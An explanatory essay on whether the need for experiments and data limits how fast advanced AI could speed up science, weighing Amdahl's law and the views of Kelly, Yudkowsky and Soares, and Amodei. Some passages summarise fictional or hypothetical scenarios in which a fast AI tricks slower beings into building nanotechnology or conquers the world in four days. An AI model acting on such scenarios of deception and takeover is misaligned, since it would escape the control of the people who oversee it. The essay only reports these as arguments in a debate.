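# Experiments, data and the physical world as limits on how fast advanced AI can advance science and technology

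## What the question is and how waiting limits a speed-up

Science and engineering require both thinking and physical work. A chemist works out on paper which molecule might treat a disease, then has to make it and test it on cells, animals and eventually people. An engineer calculates the shape of a wing, then builds one and bends it until it breaks. While people did all the thinking, there was little reason to ask whether the thinking or the physical work slowed the other down. But artificial intelligence (AI) programs already do much of the reading, guessing, calculating and writing in many fields. If they come to do all of it faster and better than any human researcher, the thinking in a ten-year project might take weeks, but the cells would still grow at the same rate. How much faster would science and technology then advance?

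In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of one AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies have no bodies, but they can order materials, operate laboratory equipment through a computer and direct human technicians. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research group Epoch AI proposes that forecasters also choose one technology, such as a space probe that builds copies of itself, fix their assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long the work would take. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI may become but hardly at all about how difficult any given technology is to develop.

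Even a billion such researchers could not find the answers by thinking alone. Several explanations usually fit everything people already know, and choosing between them takes a new observation. The result then changes which questions are worth asking next, so research alternates between guessing and testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Peltz picked two, based on the literature and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the AI's three did. Peltz still needed the tests to find out which of the five drugs helped.

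Mathematics is different. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and it can run a piece of code and score the result, so a program can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, connects this nearly free checking with AI's recent progress on mathematical problems that had stood open for decades. In biomedicine each test is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer. Mathematics and most software therefore fall outside the question. (Software that steers a car or a chemical plant does need trials in the world.)

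Scientists who work in laboratories already notice the difference. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said that their main bottleneck, the step that limits the overall speed of their work, had moved towards later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey team recruited respondents through online panels, which may have brought in too many keen users of AI, and the answers are scientists' impressions of where the bottleneck lies, not measurements of time.

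### The speed-up formula

A short formula shows how much waiting matters. Write *w* for the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the world (for cells to grow, parts to arrive, a committee to meet) and *s* for the number of times faster thinking becomes. The waiting takes as long as before. The thinking, which filled the remaining share 1 − *w*, shrinks to (1 − *w*)/*s*. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new:

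*S* = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate the idea with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies their book on the dangers of AI. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, so the whole trip takes 1.2 hours, a speed-up of 2.5. Travel represents thinking, so *w* is one third and *s* is 10. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so the speed-up could never exceed 3.

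With *w* at 20%, unlimited thinking speed gives a speed-up of 1/0.2, or 5 times. The table gives *S* for some other values.

| Share of time spent waiting (*w*) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking unlimitedly fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The argument comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, doubted the value of machines with many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary runs were housekeeping, which apparently had to be done one step at a time. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but probably could not cut it by two-thirds, so adding processors could speed up the work by at most five to seven times. Engineers later wrote the argument as a formula and named it Amdahl's law.

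Estimates of *w* for real research vary widely. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address perhaps 90% of what slows pure mathematics, for a ceiling of 10 times, and perhaps 30% in commercial aviation, for a ceiling of about 1.4 times. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, asked eight senior biomedical researchers to break down projects they had led. The projects lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive work took 73% of the time, which leaves a *w* of 27% and a ceiling of 3.7 times. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, also writing about biomedicine, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project. That would make *w* 95%, and doing both tasks a hundred times faster would save less than 5% of the time.

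The 27% and 95% figures differ mostly because the authors classify the work differently. Blekhman's 5% is an illustration, and it omits designing experiments, analysing data and writing. Hebenstreit and colleagues count all of these as cognitive work, but they also count ethics approval and publication, which consist largely of waiting for other people. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. If *w* includes time in the queue, 27% is too low, and 95% is almost certainly too high.

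### Why the waiting share can change

The formula treats *w* as fixed, and most of the dispute is about whether that is right. A good thinker can reorganise the work. For example, the shopper with the new car can write the list on the way, send a companion down the other aisles, or buy a month's food at once and make fewer trips.

In research, much of the reorganising consists of turning serial work into parallel work. Two steps are serial when one has to wait for the other to finish, and parallel when neither needs the other's result. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred candidate materials and each test takes a week. If no test depends on another, a hundred test rigs can finish in a week what would take one rig almost two years. But if each material is an improvement on the last, and nobody can design number forty before seeing how number thirty-nine behaved, the work takes a hundred weeks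 however many rigs there are. A better thinker might still reach the goal in ten rounds instead of a hundred, but nobody can finish in less time than it takes to complete the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

The formula needs only a small change to allow for this. Let *r* be the number of times shorter the waiting becomes:

*S* = 1 / (*w*/*r* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

With *w* at 20% and unlimited thinking speed, *S* is 5 × *r*. If reorganising makes the waiting ten times shorter (*r* = 10), the ceiling rises from 5 to 50. The main questions are therefore how large *r* can be and whether some part of the waiting cannot be shortened at all.

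Hebenstreit and colleagues consider an imaginary project that takes 36 months: 24 of thinking, 9 of laboratory work that machines can speed up, and 3 of biological time that nothing can shorten. If thinking becomes 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the thinking takes about a week and the laboratory work about eleven days. With the fixed three months, the project takes 3.6 months in total, a speed-up of 10. The fixed time grows from 8% of the project to 83%. However much better the machines get, this project cannot go more than 12 times faster. These results depend on the three-month figure, which is an assumption, and the researchers note that research on whole animals has larger fixed times.

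Computer engineers ran into the same weak point decades ago. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three programs whose serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's law would have capped those speed-ups at about 110 to 200 times. Gustafson explained that users with a bigger machine make the problem larger, with a finer grid or more time steps, until it fills the time they have, and the serial part hardly grows.

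The lesson applies only in part to research. A much larger population of thinkers could study far more diseases in a year than people do now, and Gustafson's arithmetic applies to that total. But someone who wants a particular result, such as a drug for one disease, has a problem of fixed size, so Amdahl's arithmetic still applies. Some of the disagreement about AI and science is between people thinking about total output and people thinking about the date of a single result.

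Laboratories can cut their waiting time. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company built its own facility for animal tests, had protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from rebuilding the laboratory and owed little to AI. That seems right about Capable, but it is weaker as a general argument against AI, because planning such a rebuild is itself intellectual work, although funding and construction are not.

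### Four kinds of limit

How large *r* can be depends on what researchers are waiting for. There are at least four kinds of waiting, and extra thinking helps with some more than others.

Sometimes the information needed to settle a question is missing because nobody has made the observation yet. Amodei's example is particle physics, which has many theories and too little accelerator data to choose among them. More intelligence would not help much there, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, arguably also belong here, because a forecaster never knows the starting state exactly. Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to predict them only marginally further ahead than today's computers can. But sometimes information that seems to be missing is already in old data, unnoticed, and thinking alone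 may find it.

A laboratory may instead know which tests it wants to run but lack the benches, instruments or staff to run enough of them each day. Money and machines help relieve this shortage. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that handled 16 samples at a time and completed 688 experiments in eight days. At half a day per experiment, a chemist working by hand would have needed 344 days. The gain came mainly from running experiments in parallel and around the clock, and much less from speeding up individual steps.

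Some processes take a fixed time. Cells divide at a certain rate, and some mouse models of disease give a first useful result only after the animals have grown old. One researcher surveyed by Hebenstreit and colleagues had to wait three months after the treatment to look for an effect. More equipment lets a laboratory run many such experiments at once, but it doesn't shorten any of them. The only way to avoid the wait is to find a different test that yields the same knowledge sooner, which is an intellectual problem.

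Rules and institutions also make researchers wait. According to Blekhman, a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Average times for ethics approval range from 50 to 138 days in the studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected. Universities, funders and governments could shorten these delays, though part of the delay protects patients and the public. A cleverer researcher gains little here without the power to change the rules.

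Most projects face several of these limits at once, and easing one exposes the next. Amdahl, though sceptical of parallel machines, remarked that computer engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, and that it was always hard to foresee how they would deal with the next.

### What counts as progress, and three views of its speed

The question is how soon a working drug, engine or material exists, along with any factory needed to produce it. How fast the public adopts it is a separate question with its own causes. Duraisamy's list of what slows aviation mixes the two. It includes prototypes and thousands of hours of physical tests, but also retraining pilots and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If he left out retraining and fleet replacement, his ceiling of 1.4 would be higher.

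There are three main views on how much the physical world limits the speed-up. Some, including Kevin Kelly in The Technium's *Thinkism*, think it sets the pace, because experiments take calendar time and no amount of intelligence can replace them. Others, including Yudkowsky and Soares, think better reasoning can replace most experiments, because a good enough reasoner learns so much from each observation, and finds so many ways round slow tests, that the need for data is a far weaker limit than it looks. A third group, including Amodei, expects progress to speed up greatly, with perhaps fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology in five to ten years, but within limits, because some experiments have to be done one after another however clever the people or machines planning them.

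## The view that the physical world sets the pace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published "Thinkism" on his blog, The Technium, in late 2008. Thinkism was his name for the belief that anyone clever enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it. Kelly attacked the idea of the Singularity, when a machine smarter than people designs still smarter machines and technical problems are then solved in quick succession. He quoted a scenario in which such a machine takes over the internet's spare computing power in a few hours, works out how artificial proteins fold in a few more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device, which can build more advanced ones. Kelly thought a smarter-than-human machine might well exist before 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen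 on the day after it appeared.

He argues that science needs some information that isn't in any existing record, that people have to do physical work to get it, and that much of this work can't be hurried. He concludes that there is a limit on how fast science can progress, and that more intelligence does not raise it. Later holders of the view accept most of this argument.

### Information that nobody has collected

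Kelly took his main examples from medicine, denying that any intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature. He also thought no machine could produce working fusion in a day by studying every past experiment on nuclear fission. In physics he went further, claiming that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That claim is too strong. Researchers sometimes find things in old data that earlier analysts missed, and Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence could infer a good deal of physics from a few video frames of a falling apple. But Kelly is right that reasoning about an experiment does not reveal its result.

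Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, adds that AI's best-known successes in science relied on data that people had spent decades collecting. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape in seconds, a task that once took a doctoral student a whole thesis. Duraisamy guesses that the data it learned from took about 100,000 years of doctoral work to produce. AI weather forecasts similarly depend on more than fifty years of work on simulators and on methods for combining readings from many sensors.

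AlphaFold is evidence for both sides. Without the earlier laboratory work, it would have had nothing to learn from. But protein folding was also part of the scenario that Kelly dismissed, and AlphaFold solved a large part of that problem from existing records. Whether the first step of the argument holds therefore depends on the question, and nobody can list in advance which questions existing records can answer.

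### Physical work and what it consists of

Duraisamy divides the obstacles in any scientific or engineering problem into five kinds.

| Kind of bottleneck | Examples | How far AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Deep intelligence | Insight, theory, creative leaps | A great deal |
| Routine and programmable labour | Cleaning data, repeating standard experiments, writing simple code | A great deal |
| Experiments and data | Running particle accelerators or very large computations, sampling the ocean floor | In part |
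| Infrastructure and capital | Telescopes, laboratories, a factory to test an idea at full scale | Little |
| Verification and regulation | Proving that something works, certifying aircraft, peer review | In part |

Duraisamy relies most on the need for physical work. A new airliner needs a supply chain, new production lines and test flights, and better ideas about wings don't provide any of these.

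The scheme does not separate steps that are expensive from steps that are slow however much is spent on them. A government can pay for a second wind tunnel and run two sets of tests at once, but money can't make mice age faster. Duraisamy's ceiling of about 1.4 times for aviation therefore assumes that companies keep spending and organising much as they do now. He offers the categories only for the sake of argument, and says that they overlap and that the proportions could change once AI passes some threshold.

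Physical limits can also change an experiment before it starts. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, found a possible treatment for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many people. A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin had proposed tests with material from light-sensing cells and cells taken directly from the eye. The laboratory instead used beads and a standard cell line because it could get them sooner. It would have needed better supplies to run the proposed tests as quickly, and a better hypothesis would not have changed that.

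### Work that nobody can hurry

Kelly's conclusion depends mainly on his claim that most experiments on living things take years, months or at least days of calendar time. If laboratories could collect all the missing data in an afternoon, the Singularity might still arrive within the week. But a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, and researchers running drug trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

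He anticipated the reply that a computer could simulate a cell much faster than a real cell lives. He agreed that it could, but wrote that someone must check the simulation against the real cell, and the checking goes at the cell's speed. This is a good argument about a new model of a slow process, but it loses some force once the model has passed its tests, because researchers can then run it as often as they like. They can also sometimes check a model against records of slow processes that have already finished.

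In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor attribute the slowness to a different cause, the harm that mistakes do. They compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In both cases the system acts, collects data, improves, and acts again in harder conditions. AlphaZero went through this loop in a few hours. Driverless cars have taken more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road, in harder conditions, until the previous version had proved reliable.

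Most of the essay is about products made with AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to science and social science. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy will probably require experiments on people or organisations, and they think societies won't, and shouldn't, let such experiments multiply quickly. This limit depends on how much risk people will accept, so it should slow medicine a lot but hardly affect fields such as battery chemistry, where a failed cell on a test bench hurts nobody.

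Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They cite a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Hospital use exposed the mistake, but a careful reviewer could have found it without testing the tool in hospitals. Electric power is a better example. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around production lines, which they learned to do by experimenting across many industries.

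In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked Narayanan whether an AI trained on games, code and other simulated tasks might carry its skill over to messy real ones. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against a speed limit, as would convincing simulations. He added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the difficulty of collecting data. Mistakes do less harm when a program writes a research report than when it spends a customer's money.

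Blekhman, writing about biomedicine in 2026, also relies on slow steps, many of them human. Training a scientist to work independently takes years, getting visas for foreign trainees takes months or years, and universities take many months to agree on data-sharing contracts. These delays hold up research now, but they are weaker evidence about a future in which AI does all the cognitive labour, because much of the training and hiring would then be unnecessary. Breeding mice with the right genes would still take many months.

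### The 2013 reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly, splits the dispute into two questions: how much information a reasoner needs to reach a conclusion, and whether anyone can speed up experiments.

The blogger argued that people often fail to use the information they have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first well-documented flight came in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about thirty bronze gears from around 100 BC, showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, and some 1,400 years passed before anyone made gearing as complex. Such cases show that an invention can be possible for centuries before anyone makes it, but they are weaker evidence about discoveries. Another of the blogger's examples, the lens, is at least 2,700 years old. It partly supports Kelly, because people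 discovered cells by building microscopes and looking through them.

The blogger also cited a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, which holds about 168 bits of information. The blogger took this to suggest that breakthroughs may need far less data than people suppose. But the participants already knew Napoleon's face. They only had to pick him out from the faces they remembered, and they would have learned little from a similar picture of a stranger. A reasoner that already knows a lot needs few new observations to choose among the possibilities it has, but it must have that knowledge first.

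The blogger's answer on experiments is stronger, and lists four ways to speed them up: run each one faster, use less material, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. One robotic system tested 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. With better sensors, a laboratory might learn from ten cells what used to take a million, and a better thinker might learn from ten experiments what others learn from a thousand. Kelly hardly considered any of this in his essay, and wrote as if the number of experiments were fixed, when it depends partly on who plans them.

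*Think Twice* also questions Kelly's assumption that extending life indefinitely requires knowing how cells age. Doctors might instead repair the damage from aging faster than it builds up, which could take much less knowledge. Whether that would work is uncertain, but choosing an easier route to the same goal is one of the main ways thinking reduces the need for experiments.

Kelly's point about slow processes still holds against most of this. If a process takes a fixed time, only running each experiment faster would help. For cells, the blogger could only hope that chemists might build networks of reactions that imitate a cell at higher speed. The blogger granted that physical experiments would remain necessary, and then suggested that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds. But thinking ten million times faster wouldn't shorten the experiments, and would only give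 the superintelligence more time to think while it waits.

### Little speed-up, or no instant discoveries

The blogger also took Kelly to believe that such a speed-up in thinking would do almost nothing for science. But Kelly had written that a super AI would undoubtedly accelerate science, and that he hoped the acceleration would be significant. His view includes the weak claim that discoveries won't come instantly however smart the machine is, but people often take him to mean that even unlimited cognitive labour would speed up progress only a little. Kelly's opening encourages this confusion by telling readers not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes, which does not follow from the weak claim. If "many generations of experiments" took thirty years instead of three hundred, many of his readers would live to see the results.

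Duraisamy comes close to the strong claim about aviation, where he rules out a tenfold speed-up under any circumstances, though he thinks even a 1.4-fold speed-up would transform the industry. He expects larger speed-ups in other fields. Blekhman makes the strong claim only about the present, and expects AI to transform science eventually. He compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which raised measured productivity only after more than a decade, once organisations had rearranged their work around them.

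Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades, but they are referring mainly to the spread of AI through the economy. In a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe their thesis as "a very weak claim" and say they are not AI sceptics. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside the machines, so AI systems could not remove them by improving their own design. They admit in a footnote that the thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve such self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) gave this condition more prominence in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, where he said that the framework holds unless some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, intervenes. This condition is hard to reconcile with a ceiling unrelated to intelligence, because better machines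 would make no difference to limits that lay wholly outside them.

In a note from the same year, Narayanan emphasizes people more than laboratories as a limit on progress. He expects that even if AI did every task that anyone could clearly specify, humans would remain a bottleneck in the hard-to-define work between those tasks. He also points out that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. These are reasons to expect a smaller speed-up, but they don't depend on the physical world and would apply to mathematics as much as to medicine.

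Meanwhile, the opposing position has changed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises what many people who expect superintelligence now believe, including that it might compress a century of technological progress into a decade. That tenfold speed-up is far slower than Kelly's scenario of nanotechnology by courier within days, and it is compatible with the weak claim. To rule it out, someone who holds the physical-world view has to show that at least a tenth of the time now spent on research is waiting that no planner could remove. Duraisamy's figure for aviation and Blekhman's for biomedicine are far above a tenth, but both describe work as people organise it today.

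Very few estimates allow for reorganisation. Epoch AI could find only one public example of an estimate of how fast a specific technology could advance given assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar-power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks. If that is right, physical limits would allow a known design to be copied very quickly. The estimate does not cover how long it would take to invent the design and make the first one work.

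## The view that better thinking can replace most experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares make the fullest case for the opposite view, that a good enough thinker would need very few experiments. It is in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), on the same page as the shopping trip, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

### How much evidence people waste

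The idea goes back to *That Alien Message*, a parable Yudkowsky published in 2008. In the story, people are much cleverer than they are now, and the stars begin to flicker in a code that carries a picture from a universe with different physics. The picture takes about seven weeks to arrive and holds about four million bits. The next one comes ten years later. From a few such pictures, physicists work out much of the other universe's physics. The senders are slow and not very bright, and humanity eventually tricks them into building nanotechnology within three of the senders' days. The humans in the story represent a fast AI, with the senders in our place.

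Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He grants that, on average, one new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining explanations, weighted by how likely they are. Even so, twenty perfectly chosen bits could pick out one explanation from a million, and an ordinary photograph holds millions of bits. Most of those bits are redundant or irrelevant to the question, though, so the raw count greatly overstates what anyone could learn from the photograph.

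Yudkowsky's story is fiction, so it can't be evidence for the claim. It also gives the other side some support, because even his imaginary geniuses need new observations, although very few. After years of work on the first picture, two rival theories survive, and the best minds on Earth can't choose between them. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to decide, and the third picture forces a major revision of the winning theory.

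Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) addresses the objection that fast thinking is useless without fast senses and hands. He agreed that particle physicists wait for accelerators and that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. But he noted that most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, and inferred that people, not instruments, limit most research. This inference is weak because a closed laboratory may lack people to do the physical work rather than ideas, and some experimental processes, such as cell growth in incubators, continue overnight.

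He also conceded that building better instruments takes longer than rewriting a program, and that this might hold an AI back. He responded by picturing the AI as a whole civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, drawing every possible inference from what it receives and using the connection to get a faster connection. In a footnote, an imaginary AI complains that its four-day conquest of the world included twenty thousand subjective years of waiting for proteins to arrive in the post. He expected the AI would still have to wait, but that the waiting would take little wall-clock time.

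Yudkowsky thought that if someone could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. AlphaFold can now do most of that prediction, and nobody has built the nanotechnology. This doesn't refute him, because he had in mind a superintelligence that would go on to do the rest. But predicting protein structures has turned out to be a smaller part of building nanotechnology than he suggested.

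### Six ways round a slow test

Yudkowsky and Soares list six things a fast thinker can do instead of waiting for a slow test. Scientists and engineers already do all of them on a small scale.

Old observations sometimes contain the answer to a new question. In December 2004, astronomers calculated that Apophis, an asteroid discovered that June, had a chance of up to 2.7% of hitting the Earth in 2029. They then found Apophis in images taken in March, before its discovery. The longer record of its path ruled out the collision, so they didn't have to follow it for years to find out.

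A thinker can also look for a faster test that is about as reliable. Makers of sterile medical packaging need to know whether a seal will last a year on the shelf. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C of warming, so they can keep the package at 55°C for about six weeks instead of waiting a year. The faster test is unreliable if the heat causes damage that never happens at room temperature, so manufacturers also run the slow one.

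If the only fast tests are unreliable, running many of them at once may help. When a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 repeats will be right about 98% of the time, as long as the errors are independent. Many DNA sequencing laboratories rely on this, reading each stretch of DNA about thirty times and using software to find the consensus. But more repeats won't help if the chemistry causes an error at the same spot every time.

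Researchers can also combine several questions in one test and separate the answers afterwards. Suppose exactly one of eight blood samples is infected. Researchers number the samples from 0 to 7 and write each number as three binary digits, so that 5 becomes 101. They put a drop of every sample whose first digit is 1 into the first pool, then use the second and third digits to fill the second and third pools in the same way. If the first and third pools test positive and the second doesn't, the infected sample is number 5. Three simultaneous tests replace eight separate ones. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind data that are much harder to separate, which human researchers would avoid collecting but a very fast thinker could sort out with little effort.

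Better apparatus can make every later test faster. In late 1901 the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings in about two months, when they were building one full-sized glider a year. The supplement gives more ambitious examples. An AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory, or it might design a bacterium that takes instructions by radio, so that no technician has to carry them out.

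Finally, a designer who can't tell which of several theories is true can build something that works under all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the makers of the GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that didn't. In fact, engineers gave NTS-2, a test satellite launched in 1977, a correction circuit that they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about twenty days, measured how fast the clock ran, found that it matched Einstein's prediction to within about 1%, and switched the circuit on. Because of the switch, they didn't need a second satellite, but they still ran the test.

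### Software and space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare how engineers work when testing is easy and when it is hard. Programs are very easy to change, so programmers try things constantly, write software that doesn't quite work, and fix whatever is most broken. A probe on its way to Jupiter is very hard to repair, so its engineers spend years getting it right before launch, pack in as many experiments as they can, and include general-purpose instruments they can control from Earth if someone has a new idea later.

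The comparison shows that the number of tests a field runs depends partly on what they cost. If thinking became much cheaper while tests stayed expensive, researchers everywhere would presumably work more like the builders of probes. But those builders still test their hardware on the ground for months by shaking, freezing and baking it, and they rely on physics that earlier experiments settled.

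Spacecraft failures are mixed evidence that better thinking can replace experiments. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software supplied figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones, which a more careful thinker would have caught without any new data. But faults in a probe often appear only after launch, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky and Soares use this in their book to argue that making a superintelligence safe will be extremely hard. Probes can support both that argument and the view that thinking can replace most experiments, but only if a superintelligence would foresee faults much better than human engineers do.

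### Whether the trade continues beyond the human range

All these examples show people replacing some testing with thought. To conclude from them that the need for data is a weak limit, one has to assume that better thinking can replace far more testing than people can replace.

Some evidence comes from AI that performs just beyond the human range. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft program, diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests, each with a price. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from a medical journal, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. It also spent less on tests than the physicians, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language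 Models* (2025), compares the program with ordinary AI models working alone. One of them, OpenAI's o3, reached 78.6% but ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. By organising the reasoning better, MAI-DxO raised accuracy and cut estimated costs by more than half.

The physicians were generalists, but a hospital would send such cases to specialists. More importantly, a diagnostician chooses among diseases that medicine has already described, so the result is weak evidence about finding unknown causes of disease.

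The main objection is that a given set of data supports only some conclusions, however good the thinker. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of someone with three siblings. If all we know is that the first is male and the second female, no superintelligence could work out the sex of the third. Even when the data do contain the answer, extracting it may take an impossible amount of computing.

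Statisticians have studied this second difficulty. A standard example in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) is the planted clique. A coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends, and then all the members of a secretly chosen group become friends with one another. If the group has fewer than about 40 members, no method can find it, because groups of that size also arise by chance. If it has more than about 1,000 members, known methods find it quickly. In between, the friendship records contain enough information to identify the group, but the only known way to find one near the lower limit is to search through combinations of people, and a million people contain about 10¹⁹² different groups of 40.

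More thinking can therefore make up for weak evidence only within a certain range, and the computation required grows explosively near the bottom of that range. Nobody has proved in general that a fast method can't exist there, and a better mathematician might find one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of the field, includes a warning to treat such computational limits "with a critical eye". The lower threshold, however, is a theorem, so no method can work below it.

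Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks that the relevant data don't exist for most practical tasks, so an AI that could learn a hundred times more from each observation would have no observations to learn from. Reed doubts that simulation could fill the gap, since an AI that had never done a task couldn't tell whether its simulated practice was making it better. The argument is strong for an AI confined to a data centre, which is the case Reed addresses, but much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose AI can run experiments and only needs to run fewer of them. Reed replies to a version of this objection by doubting that anyone could develop a very efficient learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

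Chaos also limits how far ahead better thinking can predict. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially, so making the measurements ten times more precise adds only a fixed amount of time to the forecast. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* answers that someone who can control a system doesn't need to predict it far ahead. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems hold it in place with little prediction. Control can reduce the need for prediction in this way, but it requires equipment such as magnets and sensors, which somebody has to build and test.

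### Whether the six ways combine

If each of the six ways made research only two or three times faster, the speedups would have to multiply for the view to hold. Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue separately that they would, but their book depends on it. In the passages Kraus quotes, a superintelligence working on biochemistry runs simulations, extracts more from old data, designs around what it still doesn't know, and uses its first experiments to build faster laboratories.

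Suppose a project needs ten 30-day tests, run one after another, for a total of 300 days. Old data answer five of the ten questions, and a new method makes tests ten times faster. If the new method works for the other five, they take 15 days in all, and the project goes 20 times faster. But the method may work only for the five questions that old data have already answered, because people understand those parts of the problem best. Then the other five still take 150 days, and the project goes only twice as fast. The second case is quite plausible, because knowing how a system works helps with nearly all six ways, including finding a good quick test and untangling mixed results. Several of them may therefore fail together when a system is poorly understood.

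The best reply is that a step stays slow only if all six ways of speeding it up fail. A thinker who sees one step holding up the rest can also put all its effort there. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013 about slow instruments, arguing that once they limit everything else, it becomes worth investing in faster ones. He added that the faster instruments might themselves take a long time to build.

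Kraus accepts that the speed-ups could be very large, but doubts that they would make something like a microscopic self-replicating factory easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. Amdahl's argument gives some reason for this doubt, because if all six ways failed for one test in ten, the overall speed-up could be at most tenfold.

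## The view that progress speeds up greatly but within limits

People who reject both of these views often expect progress to speed up about tenfold, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. The best-known such forecast is Amodei's for biology, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024).

### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei rejects instant transformation because building hardware and running experiments take time. He also rejects the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress. To work out what lies between, he borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the gain from one more unit of an input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains almost nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask about the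 "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, how soon, and what else then runs short.

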